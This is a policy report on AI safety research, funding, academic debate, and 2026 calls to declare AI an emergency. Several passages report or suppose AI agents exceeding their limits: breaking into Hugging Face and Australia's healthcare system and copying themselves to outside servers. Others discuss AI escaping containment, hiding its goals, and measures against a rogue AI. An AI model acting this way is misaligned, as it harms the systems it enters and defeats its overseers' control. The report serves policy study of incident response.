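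Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, recalled that its members saw "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, many AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work (Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*). Horvitz turned the panel's one-year exercise into a permanent one at Stanford University and described it in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

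Technical research on the most serious risks was slower to appear. When Andrew Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length.

AI researchers' support for safety work has grown. In surveys by Katja Grace and her colleagues, the share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016. Researchers apparently came to want more done about a danger they thought no more likely than before, although some may have had more ordinary failures in mind.

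### How much AI research concerns safety

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety were published from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of AI research. ETO counts AI articles with English titles and abstracts, and uses a trained model to pick out those on safety.

Newer figures imply that about 3% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024 concerned safety. ETO's *AI safety* reports that 11,829 safety articles had an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. ETO's figures for AI as a whole imply roughly 1.85 million articles. Safety accounted for 4.5% of the AI articles with an American author and 1.5% of those with a Chinese author. Part of the rise from 2% to 3% may come from improvements ETO made to the database between the two counts. For comparison,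 about 10% of AI articles concerned medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

ETO's definition is deliberately broad, covering any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. It would include a paper on why a self-driving car misses pedestrians in fog, one on whether a chatbot hides its goals from its developer, and research on bias. It excludes most research on public policy, and would exclude an article on how widespread use of AI might destabilise governments. The 3% therefore includes much work that has little to do with catastrophe and leaves out some relevant work.

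Other studies have defined safety research differently. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their main focus. It counted papers as safety research if they focused on interpreting or securing highly capable systems, or on aligning them, which means making them pursue the goals people intend. It counted papers on everyday harms, such as discrimination, as ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 conference papers for safety or ethics terms and used a language model to check the matches. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure et al., 2025) covered only generative AI, but included research on bias and reliability.

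| Count | Papers covered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2019–2024 | Safety, broadly defined | About 3% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020 | Safety of highly capable systems | 0.5% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | Safety of highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety terms only | 2.8% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety or ethics | 6.3% |
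| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from six US universities, 2020–March 2025 | Safety and reliability | 12% |

Adding ethics to the definition more than doubles Roytburg and Miller's share, but the choice of papers matters just as much. Silva's definition is narrower than ETO's, yet Silva's share for 2025 is twice as large, because researchers at the most prestigious conferences took up the subject faster than AI researchers elsewhere. People can therefore accurately quote 2% to argue that universities neglect safety, or 12% to argue that they don't.

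The growth is harder to dispute. Silva's percentages imply about 35 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and nearly 1,300 in 2025.

### People and money

The forum post *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety, and another 500 on related subjects such as policy. The estimate covers companies and charities as well as universities. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence replied that the post counted 25 people at the centre, of whom perhaps a quarter worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

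Counting safety researchers by organisation can also miss professors and doctoral students who study safety in ordinary departments. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people whose conference papers were purely about safety, but only 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper. Both sources are consistent with a core of roughly a thousand specialists and several thousand occasional contributors.

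Public funding for AI safety research has been modest. The US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI in 2023, when it was spending more than $700 million a year on AI. That was about 1.6% of its AI spending, close to safety's share of articles, although some of the foundation's other grants paid for work on reliability. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

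Open Philanthropy, a private foundation worried about AI risk, was funding work on a similar scale to these governments. Its main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research. It had already given $55 million over five years to launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. CSET runs ETO, so the best-known measure of how little safety research there is also comes from a centre launched with the foundation's money.

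### Whether academic careers discourage the subject

Grant reviewers may prefer familiar problems. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested this in medicine by asking 142 researchers to score 150 proposals, and highly novel proposals got lower scores (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). If reviewers of AI research behave the same way, they will give low scores to proposals about systems that do not exist yet, because this work has few established methods and no agreed measure of success.

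The Emerging Technology Observatory found that AI safety articles with an American author had 48 citations each on average, compared with 34 for all American AI articles. Academics who want to be cited therefore have no obvious reason to avoid safety, though a few famous papers can raise an average a great deal. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether hiring and promotion committees mark down work on AI risk.

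Peer review may have more influence on how people study safety. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a fixed set of questions. Reviewers can compare two scores in minutes, but they would find it much harder to assess a paper on whether officials would notice that they were gradually losing control of AI. An ambitious doctoral student might therefore sensibly choose research that produces scores.

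There is much better evidence that universities lack computing power and access to the newest models. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Companies also hold the records of how people use their models and how the models fail, and Strauss and colleagues argue that independent researchers can hardly check safety claims without them. University researchers can test a monitoring method on a small model that anyone can download, but they can't test whether it would have caught OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face. This may be partly why companies have more influence on the field. Strauss and colleagues found that the five companies they studied published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the six universities, but received about 50%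 more citations.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. This shift does not necessarily reduce research on safety, which made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. It does more to reduce researchers' independence, because a professor can publish a finding that embarrasses an AI company, while an employee may need the company's permission.

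Industry money may limit that freedom for those who stay. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science at four leading universities and found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The Abdallas compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. But a grant does not show that the recipient changed topic or softened a conclusion, since the professor may have wanted to do that research anyway.

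Philanthropic grants may bias research towards alarm, just as company grants may bias it towards reassurance. Strauss and colleagues believe that a philosophy of existential risk spread from AI companies to universities, partly through centres at Berkeley and Stanford, and drew attention away from harms that AI products already cause. Researchers who take neither kind of grant may be unable to afford the computers they need.

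### What universities teach and regulate

Critics say that universities treat AI mainly as a way to cheat or a tool to adopt, and the universities' published rules largely support this. *Generative artificial intelligence in higher education* (2025), by Nora McDonald and colleagues, examined documents from 116 American research universities and found that 63% encouraged the use of generative AI, 56% gave teachers sample wording on AI for their courses, and 41% gave detailed classroom guidance. About half discussed ethics, including diversity and inclusion. The documents date from soon after ChatGPT's release, but universities were still working on basic rules in 2025, when a UNESCO survey found that nearly two-thirds of institutions had guidance on the use of AI or were writing it.

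Universities have good reason to worry about cheating. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 88% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. If a degree no longer shows what a student can do, the university has failed at one of its main jobs. Universities are also adopting AI on a large scale. In February 2025 California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff.

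Universities' rules for hazardous research are a better guide to their concern about catastrophe than their codes of conduct, which deal with matters such as plagiarism. These rules cover work with radioactive material, for example. Researchers at American universities that receive federal money also need a committee's approval for experiments on people and for much research that alters genes. These universities have no general equivalent for AI, so a group that trains a model to deceive its users or write malicious software may not need anyone's permission if the experiment involves no human subjects.

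Stanford University required researchers who applied for certain AI grants to explain what harm their project might do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel reviewed the answers before the university released the money. Michael Bernstein and colleagues report in *Ethics and society review* (2021) that in the first year, with 41 proposals, 58% of the researchers who responded to a survey said the process had influenced the design of their project. The reviewers looked at social harms in general, but the same procedure could cover loss of control over AI with little extra work.

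Several universities also teach the subject. Boaz Barak, who works at both Harvard University and OpenAI, taught a Harvard course on AI safety in the autumn of 2025, and Stanford has an introductory course. Students at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have set up their own groups, which run reading programmes for beginners. A better measure of how seriously universities take AI risk would be how many computer science students graduate without having studied it, which these examples don't show.

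Dedicated centres are the most visible sign of commitment, and some predate the recent alarm. Cambridge founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, Berkeley opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and Stanford launched a Center for AI Safety in 2018. But centres that depend on outside grants and a few enthusiasts can close. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom and others had studied the dangers of advanced AI since 2005, closed in April 2024, just as governments were setting up safety institutes. The institute said that in 2020 the philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and fundraising. The dispute seems to have been administrative and doesn't show that Oxford dismissed the risk, but a university that considered the subject vital would probably have found somewhere else to house the institute.

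### Advising governments

Academics have been most visible as advisers. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. He and his colleagues had full discretion over its content, although governments and international bodies nominated its advisory panel. University researchers from Singapore and Oxford contributed to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), alongside people from companies such as Alibaba.

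Permanent research centres do some of this work. CSET (2026) says it aims to inform high-stakes decisions about the security effects of new technology. Governments also use Stanford's yearly *AI Index*, partly because so much of the data on AI comes from organisations that want the technology to succeed (Stanford HAI).

Academics nevertheless make up a shrinking share of the witnesses who testify on AI to the US Congress. Universities are only partly to blame, because committees choose their own witnesses. But academic computer scientists who have little access to frontier models can tell Congress less about them.

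### The academic case against a larger effort

Many academics would object to spending more on AI risk, most commonly on the grounds that it takes attention from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". Its proponents say that money and talent are limited, so work on improbable catastrophes postpones justice for people who suffer now from biased decisions about jobs, credit or medical care. Silva goes further and disputes who gets to define a catastrophe. Safety researchers use the word for threats to all of humanity, and Silva argues that this excludes racism that has been catastrophic for Black people for centuries.

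In Silva's figures, only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Some of this gap comes from the method, because each paper could belong to only one class and the definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore rarely have been classed as safety.

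The figures also do not show that safety research has displaced ethics research. The ten conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so both subjects had room to grow. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field or the other, so few people can have moved between them. Funding could still have shifted from ethics to safety, but showing this would require evidence that funders cut ethics grants to pay for safety research.

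The same division weakens the claim that universities would do more about present harms if they worried less about future ones. Strauss and colleagues found that only 6% of the universities' generative AI papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, while 12% dealt with safety and reliability. At least 80% concerned neither, so universities could free far more time for present harms by cutting back on that other research than by cutting back on safety.

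Other academics think questions about AI risk are too speculative for science. A chemist can measure how toxic a substance is, but nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence. But speculation can be useful. In 2009 the AAAI panel's group on near-term problems imagined malicious software that could learn and reason, admitted it knew of no such case, and recommended research "in advance of evidence" of the crime. By November 2026 the FBI was warning about criminals who used an AI agent to automate break-ins. If researchers had waited for the first victim, they would have started about 17 years later. Loss of control is also less speculative now, because researchers can study the incidents of 2026.

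The objection to weak methods is stronger. A model can score higher on a safety test simply because it is more capable, which lets a company present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, a practice critics call "safetywashing". For example, a model might make fewer false statements because it has learned more facts, without becoming more honest. But this is a reason to do better research, and universities are well placed to do it because they do not sell the models.

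Safety researchers, for their part, complain that ethicists' demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into instructions for an engineer. Roytburg and Miller think the two fields need each other, and note that both already study problems such as how people can supervise a system they do not fully understand. Hospitals face this problem when a model recommends treatments, as do frontier developers when agents write their software. Critch and Krueger similarly argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that many ideas relevant to extinction have present-day counterparts. Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh surveyed research, most of it peer-reviewed, for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found that it already covered a wide range of risks besides existential risk.

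Cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is still fragile. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two fields. A university could strengthen those links cheaply by appointing people to work in both fields or by requiring students in one to take a course in the other.

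## How have calls to treat AI as an emergency been received?

In the autumn of 2026, a group of mathematicians and US Senator Bernie Sanders called AI an emergency. The mathematicians wrote to the president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, on 16 September, and Sanders spoke on the Senate floor on 2 December. Both got press coverage, but by the start of December neither had obtained the action they asked for.

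### What a declaration changes

An emergency declaration can be a legal act that unlocks powers or only a political signal. In the United States, only the president can make the legal kind, as Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must name the powers he intends to use, which come from other laws. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, has counted more than 120 such powers. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto that vote.

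Congress wrote few if any of these powers with AI in mind. The most widely used come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president freeze assets and block transactions, but only to deal with a threat that comes largely from abroad. The act would be hard to use against a company training a model in California. Presidents also cannot assume that a crisis gives them powers that Congress has not granted. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War.

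Two US presidents have declared legal emergencies that bear on AI, though neither was about losing control of it. In August 2023 President Biden declared one over China's progress in AI, computer chips and quantum technology, to restrict American investment there. In January 2025 President Trump declared an energy emergency to speed up the supply of power, which data centres need in large amounts. Presidents can use emergency powers to accelerate AI development as easily as to slow it down.

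In the UK, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers respond to a legally defined emergency by making temporary regulations without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations can allow officials to confiscate property or stop people from travelling. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid-19, preferring public health law and a new act of Parliament.

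An AI system that shut down payments or communications across the country could meet the British definition. But the act covers only emergencies that have happened, are under way or are about to happen, so ministers could not use it against a superintelligence that somebody might build in 2030. Most warnings about AI concern that kind of future danger, and dealing with it would need an ordinary law.

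| Who | When | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden | August 2023 | Legal | To restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology |
| President Trump | January 2025 | Legal | To speed up energy projects |
| 42 mathematicians | September 2026 | Political | To have the Royal Society call the pace of AI development an emergency |
| Senator Sanders | December 2026 | Political | To persuade Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |

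### The letter to the Royal Society

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Jacob Coxon published his resignation warning the same day.

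Eight days later, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society sent its president the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, which expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for humanity and civilisation. They wanted the Society to declare that pace an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. The organisers had invited mathematicians in general to sign, so the later signatories were not necessarily fellows.

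The mathematicians had watched AI move quickly into work in their field that only a few people in the world could do, and they saw no reason to expect it to stop at mathematics. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, explained in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) that he thought this worth saying publicly because people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype from companies or an attempt to protect their interests. Mathematicians, he argued, can see the progress "independently, and very clearly".

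The signatories also told Nurse that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. They excluded even Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, who supported the letter, because he had collaborated with the industry. The signatories' independence makes the letter unusual, because many of the most quoted warnings in 2026 came from people who worked for AI companies or had recently left them.

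Mathematicians are well placed to judge what AI can do in mathematics because they can check a proof themselves. But because answers are easy to check, AI is also likely to improve faster in mathematics than elsewhere. A developer can train a model on millions of problems and reward it automatically for each correct answer. Nobody can do the same for running a hospital or negotiating a treaty, where the results take years to appear and people disagree about whether they are good. Progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to progress in that kind of work.

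AI's progress in mathematics is a better guide to its progress in hacking and programming, because a break-in either works or fails and a program can be tested. These are two of the abilities that matter most for AI risk. An AI system that is good at hacking may be able to escape the computers meant to contain it, and one that is good at programming can help build its successor. So the mathematicians' inference holds up fairly well for the fields they had most reason to worry about. It does not establish that very capable systems would act against people's wishes, and mathematicians have no special authority on that question.

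### The mathematicians who warned of hype

Three months earlier, in the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, other mathematicians had given governments nearly the opposite advice, telling policymakers not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. The declaration began with 16 signatories and soon had the backing of more than 150 professors, then of more than 1,500 people. The International Mathematical Union also endorsed it, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute.

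The declaration argued that AI companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It also called it misleading for companies to use particular mathematical tasks as evidence of a model's general reasoning, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. This objection applies directly to the letter to Nurse, which depends on generalizing from mathematics to other fields.

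Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the authors, thought AI companies were using mathematics to attract investors in "a competition to the death". He also criticised treating Tao as the voice of all mathematics, a week after OpenAI published a video in which Tao praised its products' potential for research. By September, Tao's work with the industry had kept him off the letter to Nurse, so the organisers of both appeals evidently saw a danger in being too close to the companies.

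The two appeals conflict less than they seem to, because a company can exaggerate its latest result while its models improve at an alarming speed. The Leiden appeal's other complaints, such as AI's use in warfare and mass surveillance, were consistent with the letter, and it urged mathematicians to withdraw from harmful work. The evidence also changed between June and September, with the intrusion at Hugging Face and the Navier–Stokes announcement. But an official who had read only the two headlines could reasonably have concluded that mathematicians disagreed about whether AI was powerful, and waited for them to agree.

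A third statement added to the confusion. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned that AI companies' goals were "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians. They wanted urgent discussion, but their concern was damage to intellectual work. They argued that solving a famous problem is only a means to understanding, which takes time and conversation between people. Their argument did not depend on AI endangering anyone's life.

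Neither Nurse nor the Royal Society appears to have replied publicly to the September letter. The Society's position in 2023 was much more moderate than the letter's. After the Bletchley summit, it joined the UK's three other national academies in the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. They called longer-term risks "important" but said that near-term ones "must be addressed", partly because these could erode trust and slow the adoption of useful technology. They welcomed the summit's progress and offered governments their experts' help in watching for new risks.

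The Society could have good reasons to hesitate before going from that statement to declaring an emergency. It speaks for roughly 1,800 fellows and foreign members in every branch of science, and 42 of them had asked for the declaration. It also has no power to slow down an AI company, so a declaration would have to persuade ministers to act. But the Society regularly produces reports on scientific questions, and instead of declaring an emergency it could have asked fellows from several fields to judge within a few months whether the mathematicians were right. Their review would have tested the weakest step in the letter, which was generalizing from mathematics to everything else.

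### Sanders's speech

Bernie Sanders began his speech with job losses, privacy, children's mental health and democracy, then said that AI's effect on "the very future of the human race" worried him more. He asked Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as in the bill he had announced with Representative Greg Casar in September. The pause would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules, while the ban would be permanent, according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Congress can pass such a law without a legal emergency.

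He cited recent harms as part of his evidence. According to the text of the speech published by NDTV Profit, he quoted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's healthcare system, a breach that the Australian prime minister disclosed in September. Both examples are relevant, the first as misuse and the second as a limited loss of control. The November failures he cited at airports, banks and the National Security Agency were weaker evidence, since nobody had shown that AI caused them.

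He relied on experts when describing the danger to humanity, telling senators "I am not an expert". He quoted ten people by name, including Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction at 10–20% within a few decades. The most alarming estimate came from Paul Christiano, a board member at OpenAI, who thought the chance of an AI takeover was about 50% on the fastest trajectory, with a "meaningful risk" of one in the next six to 12 months.

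Sanders made two claims that went beyond the evidence. He said most scientists believe that AI could become smarter than people in the very near future, but the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. Many have probably brought their dates forward since then, but it would take a newer survey to show that most agree with Sanders. He also said that Anthropic had delayed its latest model because it feared that the model would escape human control, but Dario Amodei had given security and more reliable behaviour as the reasons.

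Sanders's choice of witnesses is also in tension with his warning to senators not to trust the goodwill of the billionaires who own AI companies, since seven of the ten held posts at those companies. He named Elon Musk both as someone whose warning they should heed and as someone they should not trust. Critics could therefore reply that the warnings are a form of advertising, and the mathematicians would have served him better against that objection.

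His polling had a similar weakness. He told senators that 70% of Americans opposed data centres near their homes and that 46 of 47 local votes had gone in favour of restricting them, but those figures mostly reflect concerns about land, noise and electricity bills. A Politico poll would have supported his argument better, since about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

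He compared AI with an unsafe toy and with a restaurant that makes its customers sick. Officials would investigate the toymaker and close the restaurant, he said, yet Congress allows companies to develop a product that could wipe out humanity. The comparison makes the lack of rules look absurd, but regulators oversee toymakers and restaurants under ordinary laws, not emergency measures. And in both examples, regulators act after somebody has been hurt. New medicines would have been a closer comparison, because a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe before selling it.

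### How Washington and the press responded

No vote followed the speech. The bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September. Gioino compared the declaration to announcing bankruptcy in a crowded office, and recalled that Sanders had once held the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours to oppose a tax deal, which passed anyway. But she saw the speech as a preview of 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers and decide which bills get a vote.

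Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, where he will be able to hold hearings on AI and keep the subject in the news. But his bill is with the Commerce Committee, so he will need the cooperation of its new chair to advance the pause and the ban.

In *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, Curi (2026) treated Sanders's speech as the start of a political strategy for the 2028 presidential election. Sanders had campaigned against data centres before they became a major election issue, and the risk of extinction from AI might become one in the same way. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals.

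Sympathetic outlets passed on the warning with little scrutiny. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "halting development" of its most advanced models, when the company had only delayed one stage of training. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reported that Sanders had called on Trump to take action, but he addressed his demands to Congress. He said "Mr. President" during the speech, which is how senators address whoever is presiding.

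The confusion matters because only Trump could have turned the speech into a legal emergency. The White House does not appear to have responded to the speech, and no Republicans appear to have supported the declaration. Trump had said earlier that he wasn't worried about the November outages, and in September he had dismissed the idea of AI causing extinction.

### What an emergency response would involve

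Governments need plans for responding to an AI emergency as well as policies, such as a pause, for preventing one. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three situations: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model, and a model helping people make biological weapons. The paper draws on counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for events without knowing their exact form or date.

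RAND, a research institute that has long advised the American government, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* in 2025. The report divides the work into detecting an incident, escalating it to people with the authority to act, and containing it. The events of July 2026 show how each step can go wrong.

OpenAI took a week to detect this, even though Hugging Face had published its own announcement four days earlier. To detect it faster, OpenAI would have had to record everything its agents did outside their test environment and have a person or another AI system read the record as it came in.

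Escalation means deciding in advance who calls whom. Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees at three in the morning that agents are copying themselves to another firm's servers. The engineer needs a contact at the other firm, a government official who will understand the problem, and permission to shut down an experiment that may have cost millions of dollars. If the company has to arrange all this during the incident, the agents have hours to spread.

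Containing AI agents is fairly simple while they run on their developer's own computers, because the developer can cut the power or the network connection. It becomes much harder once copies are running elsewhere. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined last resorts, including shutting down the internet, setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to destroy electronics, and releasing other AI systems to hunt the rogue one. All would be hard to carry out, might fail, and could do enormous damage. It therefore makes sense to spend money on the early stages, when turning off a few servers is still enough.

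Governments had parts of such a system in place by late 2026. The EU's voluntary code for the most capable models gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company. Both periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. For the July attack, they would have begun on 20 July, a week after it ended.

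California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts loss of control as a critical incident if it kills or injures somebody, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. A state that wanted to learn from near misses, as aviation regulators do, would have to widen the definition.

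The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to their existing plans for responding to cyberattacks. The government was weaker at investigating incidents afterwards. After the November outages, Giella reported, members of Congress called on Trump to restore the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Biden-era body of officials and industry experts that studied major incidents. The administration had dismissed its members in January 2025.

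These measures would mostly help officials learn what had happened. They would do much less to settle who could order a company to stop. A plan that settled this would cost little compared with a pause, and would also help with AI agents run by a criminal gang. Asking for such a plan may therefore be less exciting but more promising than asking for an emergency declaration.

### What happened after climate emergency declarations

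The best evidence on political declarations of emergency comes from climate change. Since 2016 more than 2,000 governments, most of them local, have declared a climate emergency, with the largest wave in 2019. Almost all of these declarations were political and gave governments no new powers.

The British House of Commons approved a declaration of a climate emergency on 1 May 2019. Eight weeks later, the UK became the first large economy to set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. The declaration can hardly have started the work on that law, because ministers had asked their climate advisers about such a target the previous October, and the advisers published their recommendation the day after the declaration. The protests behind the declaration may have made the law easier to pass.

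Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019. The next day the government approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline. Ministers said they would spend the proceeds on clean energy, but the timing showed that the declaration did little to constrain them.

More than 300 of the UK's roughly 400 local councils also declared a climate emergency. In *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* (2021), Candice Howarth, Matthew Lane and Sam Fankhauser argued that many councils lacked the money and powers to deliver what they had promised. In 2023 volunteers for the campaign group Climate Emergency UK scored every council on its climate action, and the average score was 32%.

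A low average does not prove that declarations are useless, because the councils might have done even less without them. Comparing councils that declared with those that did not wouldn't settle the question, because councils that already cared about the climate were more likely to declare and would probably have done more anyway. A fair test would compare councils that were alike beforehand, such as those where the motion narrowly passed and those where it narrowly failed.

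Experiments on climate language can isolate the effect of the word "emergency". Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart gave Americans news stories that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" (*Upping the ante?*, 2021). The stronger terms did not make readers more willing to support policies or take action, and "emergency" made the news seem somewhat less credible. In a survey experiment with more than 5,000 Americans, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) found that "climate emergency" created no more sense of urgency than the familiar "climate change".

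These results may not carry over to AI. People had heard about climate change for 30 years and most had made up their minds, so they learned little from a new label. Many voters and legislators have thought about AI risk for only a year or two. Still, campaigners have little evidence that the word "emergency" is effective by itself. The British and Canadian cases suggest that a declaration achieves most when a specific measure is already close to adoption, as the net zero target was. No AI measure of similar scope was that close to passing in Congress in December 2026.

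### Fatigue, overreach and credibility

People may stop responding to emergencies if too many are declared. The United States has dozens of legal national emergencies in force, including one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A declaration is more informative when it comes from a person or body that rarely makes one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is a true emergency. If an academy would declare an emergency in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 20% of cases where it is not, its declaration should raise the official's estimate to about 31%. If the academy declares emergencies so readily that those figures are 90% and 60%, the estimate should rise only to about 14%.

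This is a reason for the Royal Society to use the word "emergency" selectively, and also a reason to ask it in particular to call AI an emergency. People would take an academy that hardly ever uses the word more seriously than a politician who uses strong language about many subjects.

Others worry about how governments use emergencies. The geographer Mike Hulme argued in *Climate emergency politics is dangerous* (2019) that emergency language encourages people to put a single goal above everything else and to lose patience with democratic debate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise count declaring an emergency among the "extraordinary" measures that need special justification. Events in the United States lend some support to this concern. In 2019 Congress refused to give President Trump all the money he wanted for a border wall, so he declared an emergency and took funds meant for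 military construction. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution.

Sanders's declaration does not raise that problem, because he asked the legislature to pass laws. The objection is much stronger against calls for the president to use legal emergency powers over AI, which would give wide discretion to a man who doubts the danger and wants America to develop AI faster than China. Time limits help, such as the 30-day maximum for regulations under the British act. But a short limit suits a flood better than a technology that keeps advancing, because a government that had to renew its powers every month would in effect be governing AI by decree.

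The remaining worry is what happens if the predicted disaster does not occur. Sanders expected to be called an alarmist. He conceded that his critics might be right, but said that he "would rather be safe than sorry". That reply is sound only if the downsides of a pause are small compared with the risk, and he said little about those downsides.

It also does not protect the experts he quoted. If December 2027 comes without an AI takeover, opponents will remind Congress of Christiano's figure of six to 12 months. This would not refute the warning, because if the risk were 10%, there would be no takeover nine times out of ten. But few voters will remember the probability unless the people giving the warning state it as prominently as the danger. They could also say in advance what evidence would make them less worried, such as a year in which independent evaluators found no agents acting outside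 their instructions.

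## What can hearings and briefings do?

A hearing can make companies answer questions in public, and a briefing can introduce a busy legislator to AI risk in about an hour. Neither changes the law by itself. In the month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Senator Bernie Sanders held a closed briefing at the US Capitol and the New York City Council held a long public hearing. The two events reached different audiences and left very different records.

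### Powers, audiences and records

| Tool | What it can compel | Who hears it | Record | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Testimony and documents, if the body issues a subpoena | Legislators, press and public | Transcript or video | Making companies commit themselves in public |
| Private briefing | Nothing | Legislators who choose to attend | Usually none | Answering basic questions that legislators would not ask on camera |
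| Parliamentary inquiry | Testimony, within the country | A committee, then anyone who reads its report | Evidence and a report | Working out detailed proposals |
| Campaigners' meetings | Nothing | One legislator at a time | A list of supporters at most | Reaching people who have not heard the warning |
| International session | Nothing from companies | Governments | Speeches | Finding out where other governments stand |
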